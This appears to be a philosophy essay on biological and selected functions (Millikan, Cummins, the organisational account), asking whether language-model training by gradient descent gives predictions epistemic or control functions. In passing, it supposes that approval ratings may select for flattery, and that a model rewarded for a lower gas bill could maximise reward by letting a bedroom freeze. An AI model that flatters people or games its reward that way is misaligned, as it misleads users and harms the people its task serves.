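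Paul Pietroski devised an imaginary animal, the kimu, for which Millikan's and Neander's accounts give very different results. Kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb a hill every morning to look at the red sunrise, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Millikan accepts that the state represents fewer snorf in that direction, though the kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Neander's account says that the state represents red, which seems more natural.

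Nicholas Agar combined the candidates by proposing that the frog represents small, dark, moving food. Carolyn Price argued that the right principles pick out a single function for each trait. David Papineau thinks content really is indeterminate in animals without separate beliefs and desires, and Daniel Dennett sees no harm in such indeterminacy. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* counts the problem among the important objections that nobody has yet answered satisfactorily.

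Much of this dispute is about what the frog's state represents. Millikan and Neander can both agree that frogs have the state because it got them fed. We can often decide whether a prediction is epistemic or control-oriented without settling its exact content, by asking what the consumer did with it that caused the mechanism to be kept.

Neander's argument suggests a useful distinction between what an item responds to and what it affects. A weather box with no sensor in the bedroom cannot have been selected for responding to the bedroom's temperature, but the firm could still have selected it for its effect on that temperature.

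### Is gradient descent selection?

Developers train most neural networks, including language models, by a method called gradient descent. They first define a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's predictions are. For a random batch of examples, the algorithm works out how the loss would change if each weight were slightly different, and then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it:

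s → s − η∇L

Here s is the list of weights, L is the loss, the gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets the step size.

Training repeatedly adjusts one network rather than choosing the best of many, so it looks more like modification than selection. But *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes training as a form of artificial selection, because arrangements of weights that reduce prediction error are more likely to survive it. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, also accept training as a source of selection, as long as it favoured an internal state because the information the state carried helped the system to persist or reproduce. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that language models face serious and neglected difficulties in meeting this kind of condition. Which view is right depends largely on which version of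 the theory we use.

Wright's formula easily covers gradient descent, since a pattern of weights that lowers the loss may well be there because it lowers the loss. Neander's 1991 definition just as easily excludes it, since a network has no genes or ancestors in her sense. Neither result counts for much, because Wright's formula also covers the hose and Neander was defining functions in physiology.

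Whether Millikan's theory applies depends on whether each updated network is a reproduction of the one before. One reason to think so is that nearly every weight after a step has almost the same value as before, and has it because the previous network had it. If a pattern was already lowering the loss, that is part of the reason later networks have it too. One objection is that the algorithm overwrites the network instead of copying it. A boulder's shape today depends on its shape yesterday, but today's boulder is not a copy of yesterday's. Another is that the algorithm calculates new values that no earlier network had, whereas Millikan requires earlier items to have performed the function. This second objection is less serious than it looks, because a half-formed pattern usually did some of the same work, only less well. If overwriting counts as inheritance, Buller's weak theory is even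 easier to satisfy, since it does not require rivals.

Garson's revised definition is the most demanding because it requires a population. A whole network belongs to a population only if developers train several networks and keep the best. But a single network may also contain a population. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats the initial random weights as variation, from which gradient descent amplifies the patterns that reduce error.

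These patterns would form a population in Garson's sense only if they shared a resource, and the best candidate is the remaining prediction error. Suppose two pathways contribute amounts *a* and *b* to a prediction *a* + *b*, the right answer is *y*, and the loss is ½(*y* − *a* − *b*)². Each training step then changes both amounts by η(*y* − *a* − *b*), in proportion to the remaining error. If both start at zero, each ends up supplying half of *y*. If *a* starts at nine tenths of *y* and *b* at zero, only a tenth is left to share, and *b* ends up at a twentieth of *y*. One pathway's head start limits the other's growth by reducing the error they share.

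The comparison is suggestive, but it may stretch the word "resource". Pathways in a real network also overlap, so it is hard to say whether they are separate individuals of the same type. On Garson's theory, the case for selection inside a network is arguable at best.

Godfrey-Smith's modern history theory does not settle whether gradient descent is a form of selection. If it is, the most recent training that maintained a pattern matters most, and an early stage of training may matter no more than flight does to what a penguin's wings are for. This kind of selection stops once developers freeze the weights.

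Shea's theory is the most favourable, because his list already includes learning from feedback. Having only one network doesn't seem a good objection, since there is also only one rat when a rat learns this way. However, the rat tries out different actions, and the feedback is a real consequence of what it did. When a network learns from existing text, the algorithm compares its prediction with a recorded answer, and the prediction has no consequences beyond that calculation. Training on rewards is closer to the rat's case, because the network's own outputs determine the reward. I would count both kinds of training as learning from feedback, but counting training on text assumes that matching a recorded answer is an outcome in Shea's sense.

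*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) presents a theory designed for systems without populations. It requires only that a system's features vary randomly, that some states last longer than others, and that each state is about as persistent as the ones shortly before it. Arthur's example is a single combination lock with 23 lettered wheels, where the right letters can accumulate without anything reproducing. Someone who spins all the wheels once a second would need about 10²⁵ years to hit on a particular phrase, but only about ten minutes if they leave each wheel alone once its letter is right.

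Arthur counts gradient descent as another example, since weights far from the best values tend to change quickly and weights near them slowly. He admits that the gradient steers the changes, so they are not purely random, and he compares this to selective breeding. The comparison is imperfect because a breeder still has to wait for a useful variation to appear. Persistence also doesn't show that a weight was kept for something, since a weight that affects nothing has a gradient of zero and may stay the same throughout training.

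We therefore still need the working test, which is unusually easy to apply to gradient descent because a property of the network's past predictions could affect the gradient only by affecting the loss. Suppose the firm trains its weather box by gradient descent while the box is running a boiler, and the loss compares each forecast with the temperature outdoors. The forecasts may keep a bedroom warm all winter, but that warmth doesn't affect the weights. If the firm instead calculates the loss from how far the bedroom is from 20 °C, the warmth does affect them, and training may preserve a forecast that is a degree too cold.

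## Reading a language model's training as a selection history

If training counts as selection, the function of the weather box's forecasts depends on which of their properties affected the loss. A language model usually goes through several training stages, and different things affect the loss in each. The stages are easy to confuse because an update in one can be identical to an update in another.

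### One training step

Suppose a model has read the words "By dawn the bedroom will be" and has only three possible next tokens, "warm", "cold" and "dark". The network gives each token a score, called a logit, and software converts the logits *z* into probabilities *p*:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

Say the probabilities come out as 0.7 for "warm", 0.2 for "cold" and 0.1 for "dark".

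In pre-training, the next token comes from existing text. If the text has "cold", the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. This measure is called cross-entropy, and it would be zero if the model had been certain of "cold". Its gradient on the logits is simply the probabilities minus the right answer, which has a 1 for the correct token and a 0 for each of the others:

(0.7, 0.2, 0.1) − (0, 1, 0) = (0.7, −0.8, 0.1)

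The algorithm moves against the gradient, so the logit for "cold" goes up and the other two go down. If it could change the logits directly, with a step size of 1, the probability of "cold" would rise from 20% to about 50%. In practice it changes the weights that produce the logits, and in much smaller steps.

Now suppose the same model, with the same probabilities, is learning from rewards. Software picks a token at random according to the probabilities and happens to pick "cold". The model carries on from there until the answer is complete, and a person, a program or an instrument scores the result. The algorithm subtracts the score it expected, and the difference is the advantage, A. In the simplest version of this method, called policy gradient, the gradient on the logits is

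A × (0.7, −0.8, 0.1)

If A is 1, this is exactly the pre-training update. If A is −0.5, because the result was worse than expected, the gradient is (−0.35, 0.4, −0.05). The update is half as large and in the opposite direction, so "cold" would fall from 20% to about 11%.

An engineer who saw only the numbers (0.7, −0.8, 0.1) could not tell which training history had produced them. In pre-training, someone had already written "cold", and the word's weight in the update is always 1. In training on rewards, the model produced "cold" itself, and the weight depends on the reward that followed.

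The name of the training stage isn't a reliable guide either. Suppose a firm has a model write a thousand heating schedules, tries them all in a test house, and keeps the hundred that held the bedroom closest to 20 °C. It then trains the model on those hundred as if they were ordinary text. Every update has a weight of 1, as in pre-training, but the schedules are in the training data because of their effect on the bedroom's temperature. Conversely, developers class training on demonstrations as post-training, but if people wrote the demonstrations, the model is still learning to match someone else's text.

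### Predictions without consequences

A prediction about existing text affects only its own loss, so it can't change what the model reads next. If the next word in the text is "cold", the model reads "cold" even if it gave "warm" a probability of 70%, and the algorithm calculates all later losses on the same recorded text.

Pre-training minimises the average loss over a fixed collection of texts, whereas training on rewards maximises the average reward over texts the model writes. Changing the weights changes what the model writes but not what is in the collection. Pre-training therefore gives no credit for steering the text towards something easy to predict, such as a page that only repeats "cold", or for making a prediction that would have led someone to repair a boiler.

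This makes it hard to get a control function from pre-training alone. A regulator is useful because of its effects on a variable, and in pre-training a prediction has no such effects that could be selected for.

There is one important qualification, which concerns the network's internal states. When a language model works on a token, it can draw on internal states it computed for earlier tokens. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, wrote out what this means for training. The total loss ℓ is a sum over all positions in the text, and its gradient is

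∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∇ᵢℓⱼ

where ℓⱼ is the loss at position *j* and ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to the weights as the network uses them at position *i*. When *j* equals *i*, the term credits a computation for the prediction it is about to make. When *j* is greater than *i*, it credits the computation for helping with a later prediction.

A model might therefore learn to compute something that doesn't help predict the next token but will help predict later ones, which Wu and colleagues call "pre-caching". Or it might compute only what it needs for the next token, and that information might happen to be useful at later positions too, which they call "breadcrumbs". To tell the two apart, they trained some models in the ordinary way and others "myopically", removing the gradient terms from losses at later positions.

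The first experiment used an artificial task designed to reward preparation. At each position, a small network received a random number and usually only had to give it back. Occasionally it had to multiply each of the previous ten numbers by ten and add up the sines of the results, which was too much to compute well at that position alone. The ordinary model computed the sines in advance even when the sum was required at only 1% of positions, so that any given sine had about a 90% chance of never being needed. Its loss was 0.096, against 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always answered zero.

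On real text, Wu and colleagues found little pre-caching in a small model, GPT-2, but more in larger ones. Later work finds that pre-caching also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that a model's states before it started to answer carried a lot of information about later tokens in a path-finding task, but much less when the model had to continue strings from an artificial grammar.

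Such information does not prove that the model prepared anything. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that one can predict the future outputs of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, although counting takes no planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) adds that a program trained to read information out of a network may succeed by memorising the answers.

Hanna and Ameisen therefore intervened on the network. They gave models from the Qwen-3 family sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The largest model they analysed in this way, with 14 billion parameters, had internal features for "accountant" that were active before it produced "an". Switching such features off made the model less likely to choose "an" correctly. In cases where a model had failed, multiplying the features by five made it much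 more likely to choose "an". Longer-range planning was rarer, and even the large models seldom chose the earlier words in a line of verse to suit the rhyme at its end.

Pre-training could credit the "accountant" feature only for helping to predict "an", which was already in the text. When the finished model writes, the feature helps to produce an "an" that fits a word not yet written, so it may look like a small case of control. The main experiments used models that had also had post-training, which may have shaped these features too. Losses on later tokens extend the period over which pre-training credits an internal state, but still only for the accuracy of predictions about existing text.

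### Proximate and ultimate functions

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that parts of a pre-trained model could have the function of tracking things other than text, even if pre-training selects only for predicting text. They distinguish proximate from ultimate functions. A language model's proximate function is to produce likely next tokens. It may also have an ultimate function, such as giving true answers, which it performs by producing those tokens. Whether it succeeds at the ultimate function depends on facts outside the text.

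Coelho Mollo and Millière argue mainly from post-training. Firms often tune their chatbots on people's preferences between answers, and factual accuracy is one of the things people are supposed to prefer. If an internal state persists through this tuning because the information it carries helps make answers accurate, carrying that information is its function. The state keeps this function even if the model gets many answers wrong. They add that helpfulness depends on the world too, since an answer helps someone only if it works when they try it.

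Coelho Mollo and Millière make a more tentative argument about pre-training. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a network can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising sentences. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a small network that learned to predict moves from records of the board game Othello. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, but it developed internal states that encode which squares are its own, which are the opponent's and which are empty. When researchers changed these states so that one of the opponent's squares was encoded as the network's own, its predictions changed to suit the altered board. They conclude that these states have the function of carrying information about the board, though they expect the argument to work for general language models only in limited domains.

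Neither argument gives a model a control function. Othello-GPT's internal states track the board because tracking it helps predict the next move in the record, whether or not that move was good. Nothing in its training favoured bringing the board into any particular state. Likewise, a chatbot whose ultimate function is to tell the truth about a bedroom's temperature does not have the function of keeping the bedroom warm. Helpfulness is closer to control because it concerns effects, but most help does not consist in holding anything steady.

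The distinction allows a model to serve control, since it could produce likely tokens as a means to true forecasts, and true forecasts as a means to a steady temperature. But we can't add the last step just because it would be useful. Something in the model's history must have favoured its outputs because they steadied the temperature.

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that two models with identical weights can have states with different functions, which some will find hard to believe. In their thought experiment, Lucky Pre-Training, one model goes through pre-training and post-training, while another goes through only pre-training and, by an extraordinary coincidence, ends up with the same weights. States that owe their function to post-training in the first model lack that function in the second. Suppose the first had been rewarded for running a boiler to keep bedrooms at 20 °C. Both models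 would do this equally well, but only the first would have the selected function of doing it, and nobody could discover this by examining them. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) rejects this approach and derives functions from what people design and use a system to do.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, raises a different objection. He grants that human feedback could give a model functions that involve the world, but finds it odd that a fairly marginal procedure should determine whether it has meaning, since fine-tuning is not what makes language models so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is and whether its states have meaning are separate questions. This seems right, and it applies to functions too, since a firm could give its weather box a new function with a final adjustment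 that hardly changed the forecasts.

But Grindrod's objection matters when we ask about a particular part of the network. Most of the network's features may date from pre-training, and post-training may have left many of them unchanged. To show that post-training gave an old feature a new function, we would need evidence that the reward helped preserve it, for instance that weakening the feature would have lowered the scores of the model's answers.

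### Warsaw or Kraków?

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) uses an example to distinguish predicting text from getting the facts right. In the example, Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears about it and nobody retrains the language model. The model still completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". This is a mistake if its task is to name the capital, but a success if its task is to predict what people would write, because most people would still write "Warsaw".

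Williams uses Shea's theory to decide between the two by asking what stabilised the model's tendency to answer as it does. Pre-training reinforces a common falsehood as much as an equally common truth. But when people rate a model's answers for honesty and helpfulness, they tend to mark down false answers because they are false. So on this reading, "Warsaw" is a success for a model that has had only pre-training and a mistake for one also trained on people's ratings.

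This claim is about the whole model's task, and a part of the model may contribute to it by doing something else. A pre-trained model might start from the real capitals and depart from them when the text seems to be by someone bad at geography. Or it might rely only on which names occur together. To find out which, Williams suggests changing the network's internal states to match either the real capitals or the common pairings more closely, and seeing which change improves the model's performance more. The test would need countries for which the two differ, perhaps Australia, whose name probably occurs more often with Sydney than with Canberra. Performance would mean producing likely tokens for the pre-trained model and giving true answers for the one tuned on ratings.

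Whether the model is supposed to match the text or the facts, its answer is an epistemic prediction, because neither task involves bringing a variable back to a target.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* gives a third answer. It argues that the internal states of pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects these states towards the beliefs people express in text and in their annotations of a model's outputs. In Williams's example, the raters would presumably be among the many people who hadn't heard about Kraków, so they would reward "Warsaw". If the model is supposed to match their beliefs, "Warsaw" is a success even after fine-tuning.

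The working test supports this reading when raters judge answers from memory. Truth then affects the reward only by influencing what raters believe, so a convincing falsehood gets the full reward and a truth they don't believe gets none. For the frog, by contrast, being food mattered in addition to looking like food, because a pellet that looked just like a fly didn't feed it. Developers often add another step by training a second network to imitate the raters and supply the rewards.

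Williams could reply that raters usually believe that Warsaw is the capital because it is the capital, so the truth still helps to explain why true answers survived. This reply is stronger if the raters look things up. The dispute doesn't arise when the reward comes from a program that runs the model's code and checks the output, because whether the code passes doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs.

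When a model is rewarded for agreeing with people, ordinary ratings score each answer separately, and more approval is always better. This may select for answers that please people, perhaps even for flattery, without selecting for anything that regulates approval by holding it at a level. A reward that depended on keeping an anxious caller's stress below some limit throughout a long conversation could select for regulation.

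### Borrowed contact with the world

Florin Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, rejects the attempt to derive a model's contact with the world from its training. (The journal issue is dated 2023, though the paper cites work from 2026.) He grants that training is a kind of selection, but argues that it selects for adequate language, whereas a frog goes hungry if its eyes mislead it. On his view, any contact the model's training has with the world comes only through the people who wrote the text and rated the answers.

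Cojocariu also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. Real fires led people to write about fire, and their text shaped the model's weights, so fires are among the causes of the model's internal states. A frog's detector is coupled to flies, since it stops firing when the fly leaves, but no fire affects the language model now. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. Their use of "outside" soon changes, because going outside without a suit would kill them. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text the settlers have written.

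Cojocariu thinks ratings do not help, because the model receives only a number and only the rater has contact with the world. This argument seems to prove too much. The food that trains a rat also reaches its neurons only as signals, and we can still say that the rat presses the lever for food. Cojocariu's main concern is how words connect with the world, which he thinks requires an organism that has encountered things and cares about them. Selected functions require much less. A weather box has never felt cold, but its forecasts can have the function of matching the weather if the firm kept its software because its forecasts matched the weather.

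His point about coupling is more useful for control than for truth. A regulator must both respond to the current state of a variable and affect it, and training on existing text contains no such loop. But once a model is running the boiler in the heated building, its internal states are coupled to the bedroom, even though the readings arrive as text. If the weights have stayed fixed since training, this coupling played no part in selecting them, so the model can take part in a control loop without having been selected for it.

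### Which rewards support control

Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar conclusion about a robot called SayCan. A language model breaks an instruction, such as clearing up a spilled drink, into simple steps, and other software carries them out. Nobody trains the language model further on whether the robot succeeds, so in their view the robot's body adds nothing to what the model's internal states are about. By the same reasoning, connecting a finished model to a boiler does not give it a new selected function.

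Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast SayCan with newer robot systems whose training combines images, language and actions. In a 2026 blog post, they write that at least some internal states persist in these newer systems because they help the system to "make the world come out a certain way". Selection of this kind is a much better starting point for control, but it isn't always enough. If training scored a robot on whether the sponge ended up in the sink, its predictions may be for getting sponges into sinks. If training scored it on how level it kept a tray while people bumped into it, its predictions may be for regulating the tray's angle.

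The same goes for language models trained on rewards:

| What the model learned from | Who produced the token | What determined its weight | What the history suggests it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing text | The people who wrote the text | Nothing, since it is always 1 | Predicting text |
| Ratings of accuracy | The model | People's judgements, or a network that imitates them | Giving answers that are true, or that people believe |
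| Tests of code | The model | Whether the code passed | Writing code that works |
| A lower gas bill | The model | How much gas the boiler burned | Saving gas |
| A steady bedroom | The model | How close the bedroom stayed to 20 °C | Keeping the bedroom near 20 °C |

Only the history in the last row supports a control function. The reward for a lower gas bill also depends on the consequences of the model's output, but it sets no target to return to, so the model could earn the most reward by letting the bedroom freeze. Even in the last row, the history shows only what training favoured, and the model may not have learned to pursue the goal its developers rewarded.

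Being regulated during training doesn't give a language model the function of regulating anything, just as a bedroom doesn't acquire the function of temperature control when a boiler keeps it at 20 °C. Pre-training resembles regulation because the algorithm measures an error and corrects it, much as a thermostat does. Some methods of preference tuning resemble it even more, because they also keep the model from straying too far from its original behaviour, which is like having a set point. In both cases, though, the training algorithm does the regulating.

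A single rewarded answer also gives little evidence of what each token was for. The simplest policy-gradient methods give every token in an answer the same advantage, so if a schedule kept the bedroom at 20 °C, its commas get as much credit as its boiler settings. Over many schedules, commas appear in good and bad ones alike, so their credit averages to roughly zero. A setting that keeps the bedroom steady appears more often in the good ones, so its probability rises.

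## Establishing what a model contributes now

Many single-celled organisms have a contractile vacuole, a small sac that collects water and squeezes it out of the cell. In freshwater species, water constantly seeps in, and the sac keeps the cell from bursting. Some marine species also have the sac, although they tend to lose water instead. Cummins (1975) argued in *Functional Analysis* that the sac is almost certainly there for the same reason in both groups but does not have the same function. In his view, we cite a part's function to explain what the system containing it can do, not why the part is there.

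The two weather boxes have the same design and history, so an account based on history gives their forecasts the same function, whereas Cummins's account can give them different ones.

Cummins also denied that natural selection explains why an organism has the parts it has. He held that mutation determines which structures an animal's genes specify, and that selection only removes animals with bad structures. Defenders of selected functions can answer that this removal is part of why today's animals have the genes they do. Cummins's definition does not depend on the outcome of this dispute, because it concerns only the present.

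### Cummins's definition

An assembly line can make a complicated product because each worker or machine can do a simpler task, and they do these tasks in the right order. A worker may also whistle, but her function on the line is the task we cite to explain how the line makes its product. If the line makes two products, a task may be her function in making one even if it is irrelevant to the other.

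Cummins generalised this into a definition. Suppose an analysis A explains how a system S is able to do G. Relative to A, the function of a part X in S is to do F if and only if:

- X is able to do F in S, and
- A explains S's ability to do G appropriately and adequately, in part by citing X's ability to do F.

For example, the circulatory system (S) can carry oxygen and waste around the body (G), partly because the heart (X) can pump (F). The heart's thumping plays no part in that explanation. But Cummins added that if psychologists explained some mental capacity by the heart's regular thumps, it would not sound odd to say that the heart functions as a noise-maker.

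To apply the definition to a predictive model, we can take four steps:

1. Choose the containing system.
2. Choose the capacity of that system to explain.
3. Break the capacity down into simpler capacities of the parts, and work out how they fit together.
4. Find what the model's predictions add.

For the weather boxes, the results are as follows.

| Step | First house | Second house |
|---|---|---|
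| Containing system | The box, the display and the residents | The box, the boiler, its controller, a thermometer and the bedrooms |
| Capacity to explain | The residents dress for the weather | The bedrooms stay near 20 °C on cold nights |
| Simpler capacities | Forecasting, showing a number, reading it, choosing a coat | Forecasting, timing the boiler, heating water, measuring the room |
| What the forecast adds | Information about weather the residents can't yet feel | An early start, before the cold gets in |

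The last step takes some care, because other parts may do some of the same work. A house loses heat roughly in proportion to the difference between the temperatures inside and outside. When the bedrooms are at 20 °C and it is −4 °C outdoors, the difference is 24 degrees. If the box wrongly forecasts −5 °C and the controller relies on the forecast alone, it will supply enough heat for a difference of 25 degrees, and the bedrooms will settle at 21 °C. A controller that also reads the thermometer can correct small forecast errors like this one, but the thermometer can't give advance warning of a cold night.

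Now suppose the owner unplugs the box. The bedrooms still return to 20 °C, but only after they have cooled. The forecast therefore adds almost nothing if the capacity we chose was keeping the right average temperature over the winter, but a great deal if it was preventing a chill at dawn.

A part may have a function even if removing it changes nothing. Cummins pointed out that the function of his left kidney was to remove waste from his blood, although his right kidney could have managed alone. To find out what a part contributes, we therefore need to trace what it does while the whole system is working, as well as what happens without it.

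If a household connects one box to both the display and the boiler, the box's forecasts have both functions, each relative to a different capacity. On Cummins's definition, the forecast in the second house is control-oriented as soon as the boiler's controller uses it to keep the bedrooms near their target, even if the firm designed the box only for displays.

### Too many functions

Critics of Cummins object that almost any effect contributes to some capacity that somebody could choose to explain. In Millikan's example, clouds would have the function of making rain in the water cycle. The box's electronics give off a little heat, which helps to warm the hall, so the box might count as a heater relative to the hall's capacity to stay warm. The forecast also contributes to the household's capacity to run up a gas bill. If the critics are right, showing that a prediction serves control is far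 too easy, because most predictions probably help to keep something steady.

Cummins anticipated the objection with his own example. The circulatory system of every mammal makes a throbbing noise, and the heart's ability to beat at different rates explains why the noise can speed up and slow down. This analysis is correct but hardly worth making. Cummins thought that an analysis is more interesting when the parts' capacities are much simpler than the whole's, when they differ from it in kind, and when it takes a complex organisation to get from one to the other. The throbbing example does badly by all three standards, because the heart's beating is so similar to the throbbing it explains. He admitted that his view makes attributing a function more or less appropriate rather than right or wrong, which "may be philosophically disappointing".

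*Function Without Purpose* (Amundson and Lauder 1994) drew on anatomy to answer the critics, since anatomists were already using a concept much like Cummins's. Suppose an anatomist wants to know how a fish's jaw crushes snails. If one strong muscle pulls two bones together, there is little to analyse. But the jaw may crush with a complex rolling and grinding motion. A fairly weak muscle may then move one bone into position at the right moment to support part of that motion. This function is much simpler than crushing and different in kind, and describing it explains a lot. Discovering that the fish also uses its jaw to make mating sounds would not change what the muscle does when the fish crushes a snail.

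Amundson and Lauder added that anatomists can measure what a muscle does but can rarely establish what selection favoured it for. They cite experiments on model insects with wings of various lengths. Very short wings gave no aerodynamic advantage but helped warm the body. Wings may therefore have first spread because they kept insects warm, and it is virtually impossible to tell at what size selection for flight took over.

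As for clouds, Amundson and Lauder replied that scientists do not in practice give functional analyses of rainfall or earthquakes, because there is too little organisation to describe. Millikan herself, they noted, had observed that in the actual world only things with selected functions have interesting causal-role functions.

This defence works well for anatomy but less well for language models. The same model can run a boiler, write a sonnet or draft a fraudulent email, and each of these capacities is complex enough to be worth analysing. Cummins's standards rule out trivial analyses but give no way to choose between good ones. It is probably best to name the system and the capacity before looking for contributions, and to report the function relative to both. "This forecast is for control" is then short for "this forecast is for control relative to the bedrooms' staying near 20 °C". Deciding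 whether such a contribution amounts to regulation requires a separate test.

### Parts that fail

On Cummins's definition, a part has a function only if it can perform it. A heart that cannot pump therefore seems to have no pumping function, and so nothing it is failing to do. Cummins, his critics and many of his supporters accepted this conclusion. His supporters mostly said that a broken part has lost its function, and that we call it broken because we had hoped for something else.

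Neander added that we need selected functions even to recognise a malformed heart as a heart. Amundson and Lauder denied this, because anatomists identify a heart by its connections, microscopic structure and embryonic origin. Mammalian heart muscle, for example, has specialised junctions between its cells that distinguish it from any other tissue. An engineer could similarly recognise a broken weather box by its circuit board, but that would not tell her what is wrong with it. Amundson and Lauder also granted that selected functions provide an analysis of purpose that causal-role functions lack.

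In 2017 Neander raised a related objection. She argued that physiologists rely on a notion of normal functioning when they explain how bodies work, and that Cummins's original definition does not provide one.

Conley (2023), in *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction*, argues that the puzzle about broken parts rests on an ambiguity in the word "capable". A doctor may say without contradiction that a failing heart can't pump efficiently and that it is curable, because she means that it can pump efficiently with medication or surgery but not without. In another of Conley's examples, an engineer says that a rocket with an empty tank is capable of launching, since the crew only has to fill the tank and press the button. But when a villain runs towards the button, the supervisor is relieved that the rocket is incapable of launching.

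On this view, a failing heart still has the function of pumping efficiently, because the circulation depends on it in the usual way. If the heart needs medication to pump efficiently, then the circulation needs medication to deliver oxygen efficiently. Roughly, on Conley's model, a part is working if it performs its function under the conditions in which a normal part does, and dysfunctional if it does so only with some further condition, such as medication.

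This fits the weather box well. If its sensor is waterlogged, the box can forecast accurately and the heating system can stay ahead of the cold only after someone dries the sensor. The box is still a forecaster, but a broken one. There must be some limit on the further conditions, however, or a brick would also count as a broken forecaster, since it could forecast if someone added a sensor and a chip.

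Conley does not say where N comes from. It might come from statistics, evolutionary history, designers' intentions or people's attitudes. He uses N to distinguish a stomach that stops digesting during hard exercise from a poisoned one. The first isn't dysfunctional if the normal conditions for digestion include not exercising hard, but the poisoned one is. The source of N matters if the box always forecasts a degree too cold. The box is faulty if N comes from the specification, in which the firm promises accuracy, but it may be fine if N comes from what the second household wants from its heating.

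Conley's argument shows that something can keep its causal-role function even when it fails to perform it, but someone still has to supply the standard of success. He defends Cummins's definition only as a necessary condition and is happy for others to add more conditions, including a history of selection.

### Systems that maintain themselves

The organisational account is an attempt to find the standard in the system itself. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, use a candle flame as a simple example of a system that maintains itself. The flame keeps the temperature high enough for combustion, vaporises wax and draws in oxygen, and combustion in turn produces the flame. Mossio and colleagues call such a loop organisational closure, meaning that the system's activity is necessary, though not sufficient, for the system's existence.

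Mossio and colleagues don't think that the parts of a flame have functions, because all its ingredients combine to produce a single pattern. In a living cell, by contrast, the membrane keeps the right concentrations of chemicals inside, and the DNA acts as a template for proteins, which decay quickly and need constant replacement. The cell makes both its membrane and its DNA, and they help to keep it going in different ways, which Mossio and colleagues call organisational differentiation.

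On their account, a trait T has a function in a self-maintaining system S if and only if:

- T contributes to maintaining the organisation of S,
- the organisation of S helps to produce and maintain T, and
- S is differentiated, so that it generates distinct structures that each contribute to its maintenance in a different way.

The heart meets these conditions because its pumping keeps the animal alive, and the living animal keeps the heart supplied and repaired. Mossio and colleagues claim that this joins the two older approaches, because pumping is the heart's current contribution and also explains why the heart is there. The account thus fits Wright's formula without referring to ancestors. It explains a heart's survival better than its origin, because an embryo has to grow a heart before the heart can pump.

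The loop also provides a standard of success, because the system must work in certain ways to keep existing. A part is dysfunctional if the animal still maintains it but it no longer makes its contribution. Oxygen and food also contribute to the animal's survival, but the animal doesn't produce them, so Mossio and colleagues call them useful rather than functional.

A function does not have to be vital. People can live without sight, but they have to find new ways of getting food and moving around. Mossio and colleagues describe this as shifting to a different "regime of self-maintenance". A part can also have more than one function. The nose warms and moistens air, and it may have the secondary function of holding up glasses in people who wear them.

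The organisational account usually agrees with the selected-effects theory, but not always. On this account, a trait that selection favoured loses its function once it no longer does anything useful, and a new trait can have a function straight away if it helps to maintain the animal that maintains it.

Reproduction is harder to accommodate, because an animal can maintain itself without having offspring. Mossio and colleagues suggest that individual animals are parts of larger self-maintaining systems, such as a line of successive generations, and that reproductive organs have their functions in those larger systems. They admit that nobody has yet worked out a theory of such systems.

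### Storms and other simple loops

Garson objects that simple systems that nobody would call alive can also meet the conditions. A long-lived thunderstorm may be an example. Rising air carries moisture upwards, where it forms rain. The rain cools the air beneath it, and this air sinks, spreads out and can push more warm air up into the storm. The storm produces both the rising and the sinking air, and each helps sustain it in a different way. Mossio and colleagues consider hurricanes and flames too undifferentiated for their parts to have functions, but it is not obvious how much differentiation is enough.

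Defenders of the account can reply that closure is a theoretical model rather than a definition. They deliberately describe it in general, simplified terms, as population biologists do when they model predators and prey. A clear counterexample is enough to defeat a definition, but a theoretical model is supposed to help researchers build more specific models and design experiments, so we should judge it by how well it does that.

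This seems a reasonable defence of closure as part of a theory of life. But it weakens closure as a test of whether a particular prediction has a function, since a model can guide research well without sorting every case correctly. If a storm fits the model and its downdraughts aren't for anything, fitting the model isn't enough for having a function. It is safer to use the organisational test mainly to rule functions out, since a prediction that does nothing to maintain whatever maintains it has no organisational function.

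### Contributing to an organism's goals

In *Rethinking Biological Functions*, Dong and Piccinini instead define function by a list of goals: a biological function is a regular contribution that a type of trait makes to an organism's survival, development or reproduction, or to helping others. Reproductive organs therefore have functions without any appeal to larger systems. A new mutation that lets a bacterium digest a new kind of sugar also has a function, even though selection has not yet had time to act on it.

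The word "regular" excludes flukes. If someone leaves the office to buy painkillers for a headache and a bomb destroys the building while they are out, the headache saved their life, but helping people escape bombs is not a function of headaches. The word "type" allows for malfunction. A heart that can't pump fast enough is malfunctioning because hearts in general contribute to survival by pumping. Dong and Piccinini regard Conley's proposal as highly compatible with theirs, but Conley bases a broken part's function on a capacity the part itself still has under more demanding conditions, whereas they base it on what other parts of its type do.

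Dong and Piccinini consider their view mostly compatible with the organisational account, since an organism that maintains itself thereby survives and develops. Both accounts improve on Cummins's definition by ruling out arbitrarily chosen capacities. For example, neurons produce heat as well as signals, but Dong and Piccinini can count only the signalling as a function because only it contributes to the organism's goals.

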